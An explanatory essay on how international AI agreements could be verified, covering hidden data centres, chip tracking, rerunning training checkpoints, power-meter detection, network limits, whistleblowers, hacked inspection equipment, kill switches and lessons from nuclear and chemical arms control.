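*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats a verification system as only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch misuse of declared chips 95% of the time but find a hidden site only 20% of the time, a state that wants to cheat will build a hidden site.

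How easy such a site is to find depends on its size. The table shows descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten and the time each site would need for two amounts of training, assuming its chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| H100 chips | What a satellite would see | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for such a small building | 29 days | 3 days |
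| 1,000 | Air-cooled equipment like that on a hospital or supermarket | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 290 days |

In a small test, one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and a state could exceed the strictest limit in less than a year with chips that fit in a shipping container.

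There are enough untraced chips for much larger sites. Epoch AI could not link 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million untraced. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

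New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips would stop growing and would slowly become outdated, although better training methods could make the old chips more useful in the meantime.

### What the declared chips are doing

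Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips compute. They can check this fairly directly by rerunning parts of a training run. The developer saves the weights at, say, 1,000 points during training. Inspectors choose ten of these, repeat the training from each to the next saved point, and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. This takes about 1% of the original computation. Rounding can make honest results differ slightly, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat may be able to exploit.

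Rerunning a declared computation shows that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. A data centre might claim that it is only answering users' questions while training a model on the same machines. Power meters could reveal the training, because chips that train a model together work and exchange results in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that the best disguise it tested still hid the training in about one run in seven after a day, but required 93% more computing. A 29-day run would therefore take 56 days, giving inspectors more time to find it. But a state's engineers may come up with a better disguise.

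Power meters are not yet ready to verify compliance with a treaty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current of one Nvidia H200 running training, user requests and other work. Treaty inspectors would have to monitor thousands of chips whose owner wants to deceive them, which is much harder.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also limit the network links between chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within small groups but only slowly between them. Each group could still run a finished model, because questions and answers are short, but training one large model across many groups would take much longer. At 1 gigabit a second, sending 1 terabyte between groups takes 2.2 hours. If every update required this, a training run with 100,000 updates would need 25 years for the transfers alone.

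If the groups train separately and combine their results only once every 500 updates, the same run spends 19 days on these exchanges. The developers of the SL5 security standard doubted that training with such rare exchanges would work. Harack and colleagues assume it will work with little loss of efficiency, so that their verification plans don't depend on its failure. That seems the safer assumption for a treaty meant to last many years.

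### Informants and intelligence

Hiding a large project also means keeping many people quiet. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87%. With ten people, the chance is about 10%. This is the same formula as for checking chips, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes the state can't select people who won't talk.

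The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly verification can fail. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A whistleblower programme needs a confidential way to report violations and a safe country for informants and their families, because otherwise it will work best in the states least likely to punish informants.

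Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the closest to ready for use, because they need little new technology. Intelligence agencies can look for chip purchases, unusual electricity use and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. But publishing the evidence may expose an agency's sources, and others may not believe its claims without that evidence. Intelligence can also be wrong, as in 2003, when the United States presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

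### Secrets and hacked equipment

Inspecting a data centre could reveal a company's most valuable secrets. An inspector who can copy a model's weights to examine them can also steal them. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they shared the locations of their nuclear bases.

Inspectors can learn less and still do their job if a computer runs the tests and reports only "pass" or "fail". Ten thousand such results contain at most 1,250 bytes, far too little to copy a 1-terabyte model. Both sides must then trust that computer. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states inspect thoroughly before using it, so that neither can secretly alter the equipment.

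The equipment that collects the evidence is also a target for hackers. Someone with a backdoor in a chip's built-in software could make the chip store false fingerprints, and a digital signature would only confirm that the false record came from that chip. An accurate power meter can still mislead inspectors if the data centre has a second power cable that the meter doesn't measure. China might also hesitate to trust records from American chips, because their makers could have left a backdoor in them.

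*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that doesn't rely on a chip both sides trust. Network taps record evidence by copying the data that passes through a cable. Each side then repeats the computations on its own trusted machines, and they compare the results under controlled conditions. A hacker who altered one side's result would cause a mismatch, though the mismatch wouldn't show which result was wrong. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the taps are on the right cables.

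*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping every connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The taps would provide evidence of how the computers were used, but inspectors would still have to check that evidence against the owner's declarations and the rules.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare go beyond monitoring and include "kill switches" to disable chips that break the rules. If most of the world's AI chips had the same switch, an attacker who gained control of it could shut down banks, hospitals and armies at once. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch, which would reduce the danger from a single stolen key but not from a flaw in the switch itself.

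### Why small models escape

None of these checks on large data centres would show whether a drone chooses its own targets. Suppose training a small model to recognise vehicles takes 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the strictest training limit in the proposals. One H100 could do this in about seven hours. An army could then copy the model to thousands of drones, whose processors are far too weak to count as advanced AI chips.

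Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Extending it to small models would mean monitoring computers in universities and offices, and even gaming machines. This would be extremely intrusive and would probably still miss many of these machines.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that computing power may be more closely linked to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The link seems weak for drones but could be stronger for large models that plan operations or look for software flaws. Monitoring computing power could show who is training such models, but a state may need only a few chips to run a finished one.

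### Nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what a treaty restricts. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. But no physical measurement can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously, as Fujimoto and Benz point out.

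Chemical inspection is a closer comparison, because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit declared factories and, at a member's request, other suspected sites at short notice. Inspectors still can't be sure that a declaration is complete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and international teams oversaw their removal and destruction. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

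In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that checking large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons, if states prepare early. They would need affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and an initial system they could quickly expand in a crisis. But good inspection methods can't keep an agreement in force by themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although both countries had decades of experience checking such limits.
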